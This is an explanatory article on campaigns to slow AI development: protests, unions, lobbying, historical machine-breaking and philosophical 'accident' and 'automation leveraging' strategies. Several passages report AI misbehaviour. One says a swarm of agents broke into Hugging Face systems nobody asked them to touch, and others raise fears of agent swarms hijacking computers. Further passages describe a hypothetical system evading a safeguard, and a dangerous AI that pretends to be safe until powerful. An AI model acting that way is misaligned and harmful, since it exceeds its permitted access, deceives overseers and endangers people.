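# Slowing AI development through campaigns, unions and compensation for displaced workers

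## What slowing AI means and which tactics are proposed

A decelerationist is someone who wants artificial intelligence (AI) to advance or spread more slowly, though many such people would reject the name. The term covers people with little else in common, such as a computer scientist who fears a future system could kill everyone and an office worker who fears losing her job to today's software. Their proposals range from an international ban on some kinds of research to payments for people who lose their work.

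### The word and its users

"Decelerationist" is mostly shortened to "decel" and mostly used as an insult. Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel*, a blog post defending technological progress, describes it as derogatory slang from the effective accelerationists, or "e/acc", a movement whose members think AI should develop as fast as possible and without restrictions. The post acknowledges that most decels would probably not think of themselves that way, but applies the label anyway because their attitudes contribute to a slowdown.

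That test considers effects and ignores intentions, so almost anyone can count as a "decel". 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied the word to Donald Trump. But Trump has promised not to stand by while "the radical left" calls for AI's "decimation, or destruction", as Yildirim (2026) reported in *First Came Space Force. Now Prepare For AI Force*.

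"Decel" also has a more neutral sense. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defined a decel as someone who believes that AI and other new technologies are developing fast enough to cause very serious problems and should be deliberately slowed down. The usage example, from the news site TechCrunch, was about Elon Musk and others who had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in research beyond the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. TechCrunch added that such people still wanted to build new AI, but more carefully.

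Since then, people inside the industry have also called for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, advocated a coordinated slowdown of development in September 2026 so that people could better understand the risks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that several AI chief executives made similar calls that month, and that critics in China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic". The "frontier" is the small group of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Someone's position on pace is a poor guide to whether they like the technology. Rao (2026), a self-described accelerationist, summed up the case for pacing as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier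 Pacing*.

### Why people want AI to slow down

One of the two main motives for slowing AI is concern about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control of the future. A common argument is that a system far more capable than people, with aims that do not precisely match human values, could pursue those aims at everyone's expense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this with an imaginary AI that is told only to make as many paperclips as possible and eliminates human beings in the process. Others worry more about people deliberately using AI to wage war or spread disease.

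Experts disagree about how likely any of this is, as Morgan (2026) noted in an account of anti-AI activists in San Francisco. But in 2023 the heads of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged a risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics or nuclear war. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has accused governments of letting private companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

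Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* opens with Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who has suspended her degree because she thinks AI could end humanity within two years. She now volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI. She had earlier taken up biology, hoping to extend human life, and she still sees potential in AI.

The other main motive is harm to workers, especially displacement, the loss of a job or occupation because a machine or AI system takes over its tasks. Huck cites an estimate that AI could displace one worker in 11, buyouts that Microsoft offered to 60,000 employees, and 5,000 job cuts at Barclays while the bank's profits rose. These figures don't establish how many jobs AI has already taken, because the estimate concerns the future and a company can cut staff for several reasons at once. They do explain why displacement worries people who have never thought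 about extinction. In one careers survey, 35% of graduates believed that AI threatened their prospects. Writers and artists also object because AI developers copied their work without permission.

The two motives call for different remedies, because fear of extinction is mainly about models that nobody has built yet, while fear for one's job is often about a product that an employer can buy today. Activists can hold both fears, and some groups have broadened their message for practical reasons. Stop AI, a small San Francisco group, once marched behind a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All". Under a leader elected in late 2025, it began to talk about job loss, surveillance and autonomous weapons as well. Morgan reported that the new leader made the change because people who get too scared tend to shut down.

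### Three things to slow

"Slowing AI" can mean slowing any of three activities. Development is the research and training that produce more capable models. Deployment is the use of existing systems by employers, governments and the public. Build-out is building the data centres, power supply and chips that the other two depend on.

Slowing the use of AI need not slow its development. If a newspaper's union wins a contract that keeps AI out of the newsroom, the journalists are protected for as long as the contract lasts. The company that makes the model loses one customer, but its researchers go on training the next model with the same chips and budget. Such contracts would begin to affect development only if they spread far enough to frighten investors.

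A law that stopped all training of new models tomorrow would still leave today's models on sale, and employers might spend years finding new uses for them. Build-out is harder to separate from training and everyday use, because both need computing capacity. A shortage would limit both, but the company that owns the chips would choose which to protect, and it might well ration its customers before it delayed its next model.

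Campaigners call for pauses, bans and moratoriums. A pause is a temporary halt to the development of more capable models, usually until stated conditions are met. PauseAI, for example, wants to halt work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, until effective regulation is in place. A ban has no end date. Stop AI wants a permanent, binding international ban on AGI and on anything more capable than humans. A moratorium is a legal suspension of an activity, in this field most often the approval of new data centres.

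### The tactics

| Tactic | Who acts | Whom they press | What they would slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass protest | Campaign groups and volunteers | AI companies, governments | Mainly development |
| Lobbying | Campaign groups, unions, researchers, some company heads | Legislators and regulators | Any of the three, depending on the law |
| Strikes and contracts | Unions | Employers | Deployment |
| Refusal of work | Staff of AI companies | Their own managers | Development |
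| Obstruction of data centres | Residents and local campaigners | Local authorities, utilities, builders | Build-out |
| Compensation | Unions, politicians, policy researchers | Employers, the AI industry, the state | Deployment, if anything |

Campaign groups disagree about whether to break the law in protest. PauseAI requires its members to obey it. Stop AI favours civil disobedience, and its members have blocked the entrance of OpenAI's headquarters and chained office doors shut. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a Stop AI co-founder who had since left the group, held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. He addressed his demand to the company's employees as well as its management and directors, so he was asking staff to refuse work as much as he was asking the company to change its policy.

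So far, refusal has mostly meant resigning. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to warn about the speed of development. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote to colleagues when he left that "the world is in peril", though he meant several other crises as well as AI.

Compensation, meaning money or services for displaced workers, fits the table least well because people can support it without wanting AI to slow down. It makes replacing staff more expensive if employers have to pay for it, but may weaken opposition to replacing them if the state pays.

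### From pressure to pace

A tactic such as a march or strike can change the pace of AI only if it puts pressure on a government or company that can make a relevant decision. That body must then decide differently from how it otherwise would have, and its decision must change the supply of something AI needs. The main candidates are money, chips, staff and permission, which includes planning consent, a licence to sell a product and a union's agreement to the product's use.

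Local opposition to a data centre can slow AI development. If residents object and the council refuses a permit, the developer has no site, so fewer chips come into service that year than the AI company had planned. The company then either starts its next training run late or limits what its customers can do. But a higher authority may overrule the council, or the developer may find another county that will grant a permit. The AI company may also rent capacity from another provider, which would leave the pace of AI unchanged even though the local data centre was blocked.

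Reichstadter's hunger strike failed early in the sequence. It got press coverage and inspired a similar protest outside DeepMind's London office, but neither company responded, according to Morgan. The chief executives' calls of September 2026 went further because they came from people with the power to decide. But they called for a coordinated slowdown, which commits no company until the others agree. Russell compares the companies' situation to an arms race. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals.

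Staff pressure may work mainly through its effect on other people, since a rich company can usually replace the labour of one person who resigns. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity, Rehman helped to organise an emergency protest calling for government action. TechRadar reported that the chief executives changed their tone after a leading Anthropic researcher resigned, although the order of events does not prove that the resignation caused the change.

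Pressure can also work in advance, when a company holds back because it expects trouble. This effect is hard to observe as it happens, but historians have found traces of it in the English machine-breaking of the early nineteenth century.

### The Luddites and Captain Swing

The Luddites of 1811–16 had different demands in different counties. Nottinghamshire stocking-makers wanted their old piece rates and an end to cheap stockings cut from wide cloth. Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, wanted employers to remove the shearing frames that did the same job. Randall (2006), in *‘Engines of Mischief’*, found that fear of retaliation had helped to delay the introduction of those frames before 1812. Nottingham employers agreed to better rates in 1811, he writes, but many ignored the deal. The state responded to the Luddites with 12,000 troops and a law that made frame-breaking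 punishable by death. By the 1820s few croppers could find work, according to Spartacus Educational's *Cloth Dressers*.

The Captain Swing riots, named after another invented leader, began in Kent in August 1830. Farm labourers demanded higher wages and destroyed threshing machines, which were taking work that had supplied up to half of their winter income. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, found that the probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with the machines and 13.6% in those without. To test whether the machines were a cause, they used soil type, which predicted where farmers grew wheat and bought threshers but had no link to earlier unrest, and they still found an effect. It appeared weaker near industrial towns, where labourers could find other jobs. Courts passed 252 death sentences. Randall (2009), in *Captain Swing*, reports 19 executions and 481 people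 transported to Australia.

Caprettini and Voth explain why people rioted, but not whether it worked. In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm (1952) thought it sometimes did. In his view, machine-breaking could not stop industrial capitalism, but it delayed particular machines in particular places, probably most successfully in 1830. The labourers soon lost their wage gains, yet the threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". The delay was in deployment, since the machine had existed since 1786. Hobsbawm could not tell how much of the delay to credit to the rioters, because many farmers also disliked the machines. In one part of Wiltshire, some farmers left theirs out for the crowd to break.

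## Public campaigns for a pause or a ban

The first large campaign to slow AI development was the open letter of March 2023. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on the risks of powerful technologies, asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. According to Morgan, more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed, but the laboratories did not slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) now wants AI development to slow, but he still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023. Models at the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument applies only to technical research, because legislators could have used six months to start writing rules however primitive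 the models were.

### The case for an organised public

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI the same year, starting with a server on the chat platform Discord. Its leaders think advocates of slower AI already have good arguments but lack political influence. Da Rui and Fournes make this case most fully in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive, and the essay is also a fundraising appeal.

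Da Rui and Fournes open with a hypothetical case in which a policy expert briefs a member of the European Parliament (MEP) about catastrophic risk. The MEP believes most of it but does nothing, because acting would mean a fight with an industry that her own government is courting, and her voters never write to her about the subject. Da Rui and Fournes argue that six months of messages from constituents who will remember the issue at the next election would help, but a better briefing would not. They met a real case in February 2026, when the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support.

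One politician's remark is weak evidence, and a politician who asks a campaigner to bring more supporters may be politely declining. A volunteer for PauseAI Australia replied to the essay with a similar story, in which a politician's aide claimed that no constituent ever raised AI. Yet the volunteer recalled surveys in which four-fifths of people worried about AI's drawbacks and a fifth saw a risk of extinction within twenty years. If both are right, many people worry about AI but very few tell a legislator. People who worry about AI don't necessarily want to stop its development, though.

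Da Rui and Fournes attribute part of the silence to fear for reputation. Fournes used to work in quantitative finance, where fund managers who lose money keep their clients only if everyone else loses money too. Politicians who call for a pause while the idea still sounds eccentric risk their reputations in a similar way, and each visible supporter reduces that risk.

The argument also depends on timing. Da Rui and Fournes expect a treaty to become possible only after a shock that makes large numbers of people suddenly want to act, and they expect the chance to pass quickly. Nobody can recruit and train organisers in the few weeks after an accident, so the movement has to exist beforehand. PauseAI has built a system to alert its volunteers to such events, and first used it when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model.

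One of the essay's own examples counts against its argument, because governments agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it. Da Rui and Fournes reply that companies and states have much stronger reasons to keep developing AI, so restraint needs a stronger push. That is plausible, but it means the cloning moratorium shows only that governments can agree on restraint when little money is at stake. The essay is left without a precedent for a mass movement making them do so when the stakes are high.

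In the online discussion of the essay, one participant relayed a different worry, that a mass movement creates political will that others can capture. The participant's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, a US regulator that critics say came to serve the railways it was supposed to control. Large AI companies might likewise welcome rules that entrench them. On this view, private diplomacy is safer because it is harder to capture. Another participant answered that industry can capture a regulator however it was created, so the objection counts against every attempt to regulate AI. PauseAI replied that a single clear demand makes tampering easy to spot.

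Drift in the campaign's focus may be the more immediate danger. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI. The chapter still focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians, so many of its members are supporting a message that isn't about their main concern.

### Four groups and their methods

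Besides PauseAI, campaign groups include Stop AI; ControlAI, which focuses mainly on legislators; and Irreplaceable, a US organisation launched in August 2026.

| Group | Demand | Main tactics | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause on advanced general-purpose AI, under a binding treaty | Lawful marches, mass emails, meetings with politicians | Governments in many countries |
| Stop AI | A permanent international ban on AGI and anything beyond it | Blockades, court cases, vigils | AI companies and the public |
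| ControlAI | No development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability | Briefings and policy proposals | Legislators |
| Irreplaceable | A freeze now, and binding federal rules by 2030 | Walkouts, coalitions, pressure on candidates | The US Congress and the next president |

Da Rui and Fournes argue that these roles support one another. They borrow a scheme from Bill Moyer, a social movement strategist who thought a lasting movement needs ordinary citizens who share the concern, organisers, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force an issue onto the agenda. They count ControlAI among the reformers and PauseAI among the organisers. They are wary of rebels and refuse to ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence.

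More than 60 British politicians signed PauseAI's open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, and the group's German chapter has briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag. An online tool lets supporters send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. Da Rui and Fournes concede that the wording of these emails may persuade nobody, but argue that politicians count them. However, an email that takes a minute to send is weak evidence that the sender will vote on the issue, which is what the politician needs to know. Some of PauseAI's events were small. When PauseAI UK showed a documentary about AI legislation in Parliament, two MPs, one peer and four or five staff came.

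PauseAI is also small for its reach. By mid-2026 it had more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. PauseAI France had just over a hundred paying members. In Britain, about 20 people spent more than three hours a month on behind-the-scenes work, and perhaps 100 would reliably turn up when asked. All of this had cost less than $600,000 since 2023, and the money was due to run out in October 2026. Da Rui and Fournes said that $300,000 a year would keep the organisation running and about $1 million would let it grow as planned. Fournes was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. Fundraisers usually make such claims, but PauseAI has spent so little that it is hard to conclude from its present size that the approach has failed.

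PauseAI US is a separate organisation with three employees. It sends volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts, and its leader publicly confronts people who work for AI companies or mix with those who do. Her colleagues defend this by saying that people who join the companies otherwise hear only praise. Other safety advocates complained in the discussion that the attacks were personal and made it hard to work with her group. One commenter doubted that the public would ever tell the two PauseAIs apart, whatever their legal status.

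Guido Reichstadter and a fellow activist he had met through PauseAI founded Stop AI in 2024 to take direct action. The group has tried to use the resulting prosecutions to have a jury consider the risk of extinction from AI. In November 2025 an investigator walked on stage at a public event and served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena to appear at the trial of members who had blocked the company's door.

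Morgan reports that in the same month Stop AI's other co-founder, who was unhappy with the group's milder message, struck its new leader during a dispute over money and told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". The group expelled the co-founder, who then disappeared. A member warned the police that he might be a danger to AI company staff, and OpenAI locked down its offices, although members knew of no specific threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both immediately condemned violence. PauseAI's leaders think being associated with violence is the one failure that could become catastrophic if they react too slowly.

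### How many people march

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and several other groups marched through London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest yet specifically about AI. The marchers wanted company heads to back a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international rules. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support a pause in principle.

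PauseAI counted a little over 300 people at the march. Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the present harms of AI and co-organised the march, estimated 500. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, has called the lower number highly uncertain because nobody could see the whole crowd at once. The two groups brought roughly equal numbers, so PauseAI's contingent may have been as small as 150, though Miller thinks that is too low because many people came for both causes.

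These counts matter because PauseAI UK hopes to become a mass movement. In one of its scenarios, protests double in size every seven months as AI improves. Then a catastrophe alarms the public, a million people march on Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause.

If the crowd doubled every seven months, growing from 300 people to one million would take 11.7 doublings, or 82 months. It would reach a million at the end of 2032, well after many of the marchers expect dangerous systems to arrive. Starting from 500 would save only five months.

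A sympathetic critic made much the same point to Miller. If very capable AI arrives in early 2029, the trend would by then have produced a march of about 10,000 people, so the catastrophe would have to multiply the crowd by a hundred for the scenario to work. The critic gave a 50% chance that the doubling continues, 10% that a suitable catastrophe comes as a warning and 10% that the government responds, which multiply to 0.5%. Miller objected that the last two are linked, because a government is much more likely to act after a catastrophe than before one. He also put the chance of such a catastrophe nearer 30%. If the government then responded half the time, the result would be 7.5%, fifteen times the critic's figure. Neither man has much to base these numbers on, but they do show that the two disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how the government would react to it. Miller's scenario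 depends almost entirely on that catastrophe.

He has also said that nobody should take the specific figure of seven months seriously. The chart was meant to show that protests are growing at an increasing rate. Turnout fell in February 2025, which he attributed to having been too busy to organise properly. That explanation weakens the idea that AI progress itself draws people to protests, since attendance evidently depends on how hard a few organisers work.

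PauseAI marched again on 21 November 2026, from the BBC to Downing Street. The seven-month doubling trend predicted about 715 people. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put the crowd at around 1,000, while Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported only "hundreds". If 1,000 is right, attendance has doubled every five months since February based on PauseAI's February count, which is well above the trend, or every nine months based on Pull the Plug's, which is below it.

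### What AI company staff said in September 2026

Between the two London marches, the campaigners got something close to the sudden opening they had been waiting for. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The same day Evan Hubinger, who leads the testing of alignment methods at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the probability above 10% within the next decade. On 10 September Leo Gao, a researcher with five years at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down". Amodei published his essay on 12 September. On 14 September Altman said that losing control of the future to AI was one of two ways progress could go very badly.

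Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* displays all five statements above its call to stop development. The statements support the claim that people inside the companies are afraid, but they give less support to a freeze. Hubinger offered a probability, Altman described a danger, Gao asked for a slowdown, and Amodei rejected a halt outright.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had begun to contribute heavily to building its own successors, and progress had accelerated since about the summer. The second was the attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems nobody had asked them to touch. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

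Amodei proposed "pacing", meaning that companies take long enough to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirm that it is. Anthropic committed to giving such evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. In later steps, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, though some of these agreements would need government help to be legal. Governments would then try to reach terms with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn much more from studying current models than from studying those of 2023.

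In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which Lifland (2026) disputed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

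The disagreement is about how long safety research needs. A country with a modest lead could slow down without a treaty and keep its lead if the research takes a year or two, but it would lose that lead before finishing if the research takes a decade. PauseAI agrees with Lifland that an international agreement is needed and has never asked for one country to stop alone.

The September warnings brought PauseAI UK tens of thousands of sign-ups within days, according to Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. Miller recalled that he and one other man were the only people at the group's first protest in 2023, and said of Coxon's warning, "Suddenly the message clicks." Foot's newspaper made the message more alarming by giving a 10% chance of extinction "by the end of the decade". Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which allows six more years.

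PauseAI protested outside Downing Street that week (IBTimes UK, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026). In San Francisco, the home of the industry, about two dozen people protested outside a large technology conference (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). Two months later, London's march drew at most one in twenty of those who had signed up.

This was predictable from research that da Rui and Fournes cite. In 1986 the sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All of them believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were going and some experience of organising. A frightening news story can convince many people in a week, but it does not create friendships among them.

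### The walkout of 20 October

Irreplaceable tried to turn the same alarm into a national protest in the US. Its demand, "Freeze AI Now", was to halt development while the public and Congress decided on rules. It first listed 18 partners, including the climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March, the consumer organisation Public Citizen and the union National Nurses United, and later added four more, including a student climate network. Few of these groups have a history of campaigning about extinction. In Boston, students planned to walk out of classes to call for a national freeze and more public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026).

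KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported gatherings in 50 cities and campuses, but only about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. One of their signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", a complaint about data center construction rather than future models. KQED gave no national total, but if every site had matched San Francisco's turnout, the total would have been about 1,200, roughly the size of PauseAI's November march in one city. Campus crowds may well have been larger, since students can miss a lecture more easily than employees can leave work. Even so, the number of sites is a better measure of the campaign partners' reach than of the public's commitment.

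L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA* advertised a march on 14 November from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, shortly before President Trump was due to visit China for a summit. The marchers would ask Trump and Xi Jinping for a deal to end the AI arms race. Organisers planned marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington for the same day. Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026) reported a protest outside OpenAI under the slogan that nobody wins a race to the cliff.

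Three weeks later, Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people to Downing Street. Mills noted placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us", but the organisers' aims were more modest. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and asked the government for regulation and democratic oversight. After the two groups' joint march in February, PauseAI's leaders had reported that people who came because of present harms were coming to support a pause. By December, Pull the Plug was leading its own march, which did not demand one.

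### A say, a stake and a slowdown

Irreplaceable's programme is broader than the slogan of its walkout. It promises to win "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". A say means that ordinary Americans decide how and where AI is deployed. A stake means an economy that works for everyone, not only for AI companies and their executives. A slowdown means preventing the development of systems that pose existential risks to people and the planet.

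That last definition is closer to a ban on one class of AI than to a slowdown. A company could go on improving its models at any speed until somebody judged the next one too dangerous. The programme does not specify who would judge, or by what test. PauseAI at least partly answers this by proposing an international agency to decide when more powerful systems can be built safely.

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out a campaign to have binding rules on AI in force by 1 January 2030. In 2026, the group would gather supporters who are angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and the effects of AI on children. In 2027, it would bring workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders together with established organisations to agree on a federal programme. It would then press every candidate in the 2028 elections to endorse a say, a stake and a slowdown. The plan is for a new president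 and Congress to act within their first hundred days in 2029.

This schedule is reasonable, even quick, for ordinary legislation, but too slow for the fears the group used to advertise its walkout. If Amodei is right about what a swarm of agents might do within a year, the rules will come too late. If a freeze is urgent, supporters may wonder what they should do between the demand of October 2026 and the law of 2029. PauseAI is more willing to gamble on a sudden crisis, while Irreplaceable's plan relies on the election calendar, which has the advantage of a known date.

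The two groups also respond differently to general hostility to AI. PauseAI avoids association with it, because its leaders think that looking like Luddites would lose them support across the political spectrum. Irreplaceable aims to turn that hostility into votes. Its coalition can probably grow faster as a result, but many of its supporters might be satisfied by cheaper electricity or protection for their jobs, both of which a politician could offer without slowing AI development.

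### The comparison with the nuclear freeze

Irreplaceable cites the rally of 12 June 1982, when about a million people filled Central Park in New York, as evidence that a mass demand for a freeze can work. It says that experts had called a nuclear freeze naive, but that after the rally "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". It tells supporters, "They walked out in 1982. Now it's our turn", but the rally was on a Saturday, when few people had work or classes to walk out of.

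The freeze campaign wanted the US and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution supporting a freeze in May 1983, but neither government adopted the policy. The US began stationing new missiles in western Europe that November, during one of the tensest periods of the cold war. The two countries agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, five and a half years after the rally.

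Historians disagree about how much credit the marchers deserve for that agreement. Some argue that the movement made arms control a political necessity for Ronald Reagan, who had come to office hostile to it. Others give more weight to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, and to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. The first view is somewhat encouraging for today's campaigners, because it implies that a movement can lose its central demand and still push a government towards a different kind of restraint.

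But the freeze campaign had an easier target. The governments it addressed had ordered the weapons and could cancel the orders, and they could count many of the other side's missiles by satellite. AI campaigners must persuade governments to restrain private companies that expect to make large profits, and then to check that nobody is training a forbidden model elsewhere. PauseAI thinks this is feasible because few firms make the necessary chips. If a treaty followed Irreplaceable's walkout after the same interval as one followed the Central Park rally, governments would sign it in the spring of 2032, more than two years after the group's deadline.

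## Using job losses to win a ban on advanced AI

PauseAI expects a sudden shock to make the public demand a halt to AI development. Philosophers disagree about what kind of shock could do this. One group points to accidents caused by AI. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred point to mass unemployment, and they accept the awkward consequence that people who want a ban might first have to let automation hurt workers. The journal *Philosophy of AI* published both groups' papers in 2025.

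### Why preventing accidents might prevent a ban

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive AI. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity could ban the research needed to make AI that powerful, which they call a "cultural plateau". Powerful systems could have goals that give them no reason to destroy us, or people could reliably detect and disable the systems that do have a reason.

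A ban faces three obstacles. Governments don't agree that AI threatens humanity, companies and states have strong reasons to build it, and stopping alone doesn't remove the danger because rivals carry on. Accidents could help with the first by convincing people of the threat, and with the third by giving every government the same obvious thing to prohibit.

Cappelen and his co-authors think three features decide whether an accident leads to a ban. It has to be large enough to frighten people, though larger accidents are less likely. An AI system must clearly have caused it. And engineers must not be able to prevent a repeat with a small change to the system, because people are always tempted to blame human error or a fixable fault.

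The "Crucial Scenario" illustrates how safety work could backfire. In 2030, an AI system capable of destroying a small city tries to do so, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and the laboratories continue their research. In 2040, they release a system that can evade the safeguard, and it destroys humanity. If the safeguard had failed in 2030, the survivors might have banned the research in time.

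This doesn't mean people should let any particular accident happen, because preventing one is certain to save lives and may barely affect the chance of a ban. But Cappelen and colleagues think safety researchers should put more effort into "accident leveraging", or using the accidents that do occur to win a ban. They add that people who take this idea seriously may have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for damage over laws that require a licence before release, and that such people should blame the whole industry for an accident rather than a few bad companies.

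The value of a ban depends on how likely the other three ways of surviving are to work. The chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each given that the earlier protections have failed. One of the paper's imaginary characters gives scientific barriers a 5% chance of saving humanity, a ban 30%, good goals 20% and oversight 10%. The chance of destruction is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 48%. Raising the chance of a ban to 40% would cut that risk by almost seven percentage points. Another character gives the same four protections 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which makes the risk 21.6%. Raising the chance of a ban by ten points would then cut the risk by less than three points. An optimist about safety research therefore has much less reason to sacrifice any of it for a ban.

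The historical evidence for accident leveraging is weak. The paper cites the *Hindenburg* disaster, which it says ended the use of airships, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, after which the US almost stopped building nuclear reactors. But aeroplanes were already overtaking airships, and American reactor orders had collapsed before 1979. Cappelen and his co-authors also give counterexamples. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet people keep buying bigger cars.

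### The argument for job loss

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, share the aim of a ban but doubt that accidents will lead to one. No one can plan when an accident will happen, companies will dismiss a small one as a glitch, and one big enough to bring about a ban may come too late to recover from. They worry most that there may be no serious warning at all, since a dangerous system might pretend to be safe until it was powerful enough not to need to.

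Job loss, they argue, is more likely to happen and harder to dismiss as a glitch. Their strategy, "automation leveraging", would use public anger at AI-driven job loss to win a ban on advanced AI research. It rests on five premises:

1. Humanity may need a lasting ban on advanced AI research in order to survive.
2. Governments will impose and enforce such a ban only under strong public pressure.
3. Rapid job loss can mobilise workers in many countries.
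4. Mass job loss will come before AI is powerful enough to threaten human survival.
5. Campaigners can turn the workers' anger against research as well as against the use of AI at work.

The argument depends on AI replacing workers quickly. When a technology does this, some people are out of work while they look for another job, and others are out of work for longer because their skills are now useless and they have to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred add a psychological effect, "anticipatory helplessness", in which people see no point in retraining for a job that AI may take before they are ready to do it. If this happens to millions of people at once, they can see that they have a common cause.

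If AI displaces workers slowly, new kinds of work appear and politicians can placate each group that loses jobs with a small concession. People who lose their jobs one at a time may also blame themselves for not having learned the right skills.

### Why the plan favours faster automation

Labour protections, taxes on AI use and a universal basic income would all soften the shock of job losses, so they might prevent workers from mobilising. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They conclude that, "somewhat paradoxically", people who want a ban might support accelerationist policies in the short run and oppose measures that reduce the speed and impact of automation.

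Social movements have faced this choice before. Some socialists feared that a welfare state would lead workers to accept capitalism, and some campaigners against meat fear that better conditions on farms will make shoppers more comfortable with killing animals for food. In both cases, a reform that helps people or animals now may weaken the demand for a larger change.

For AI, the choice depends on whether paying displaced workers quiets opposition. Sterri and Skjelbred assume it does, and they give no test for when to stop tolerating automation and start fighting it. There must be enough automation to alarm workers but not enough to cause chaos or dictatorship. They think this balance is easy to strike for now because businesses have been slow to adopt AI. They also think hastening automation may be the right policy "for a considerable time".

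### Whether a ban needs a mass movement

Cappelen and his co-authors want a ban that protects humanity for thousands of years, though they admit that none of their precedents has lasted nearly that long. Sterri and Skjelbred would also accept a temporary moratorium if it gives safety researchers time to learn how to control powerful systems. Their goal is therefore easier to reach and close to what PauseAI wants.

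Governments could in principle restrain AI without a mass movement, as they restrained human cloning. Some of the pressure came from the industry's own staff in July 2026, when employees including senior executives asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement (Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

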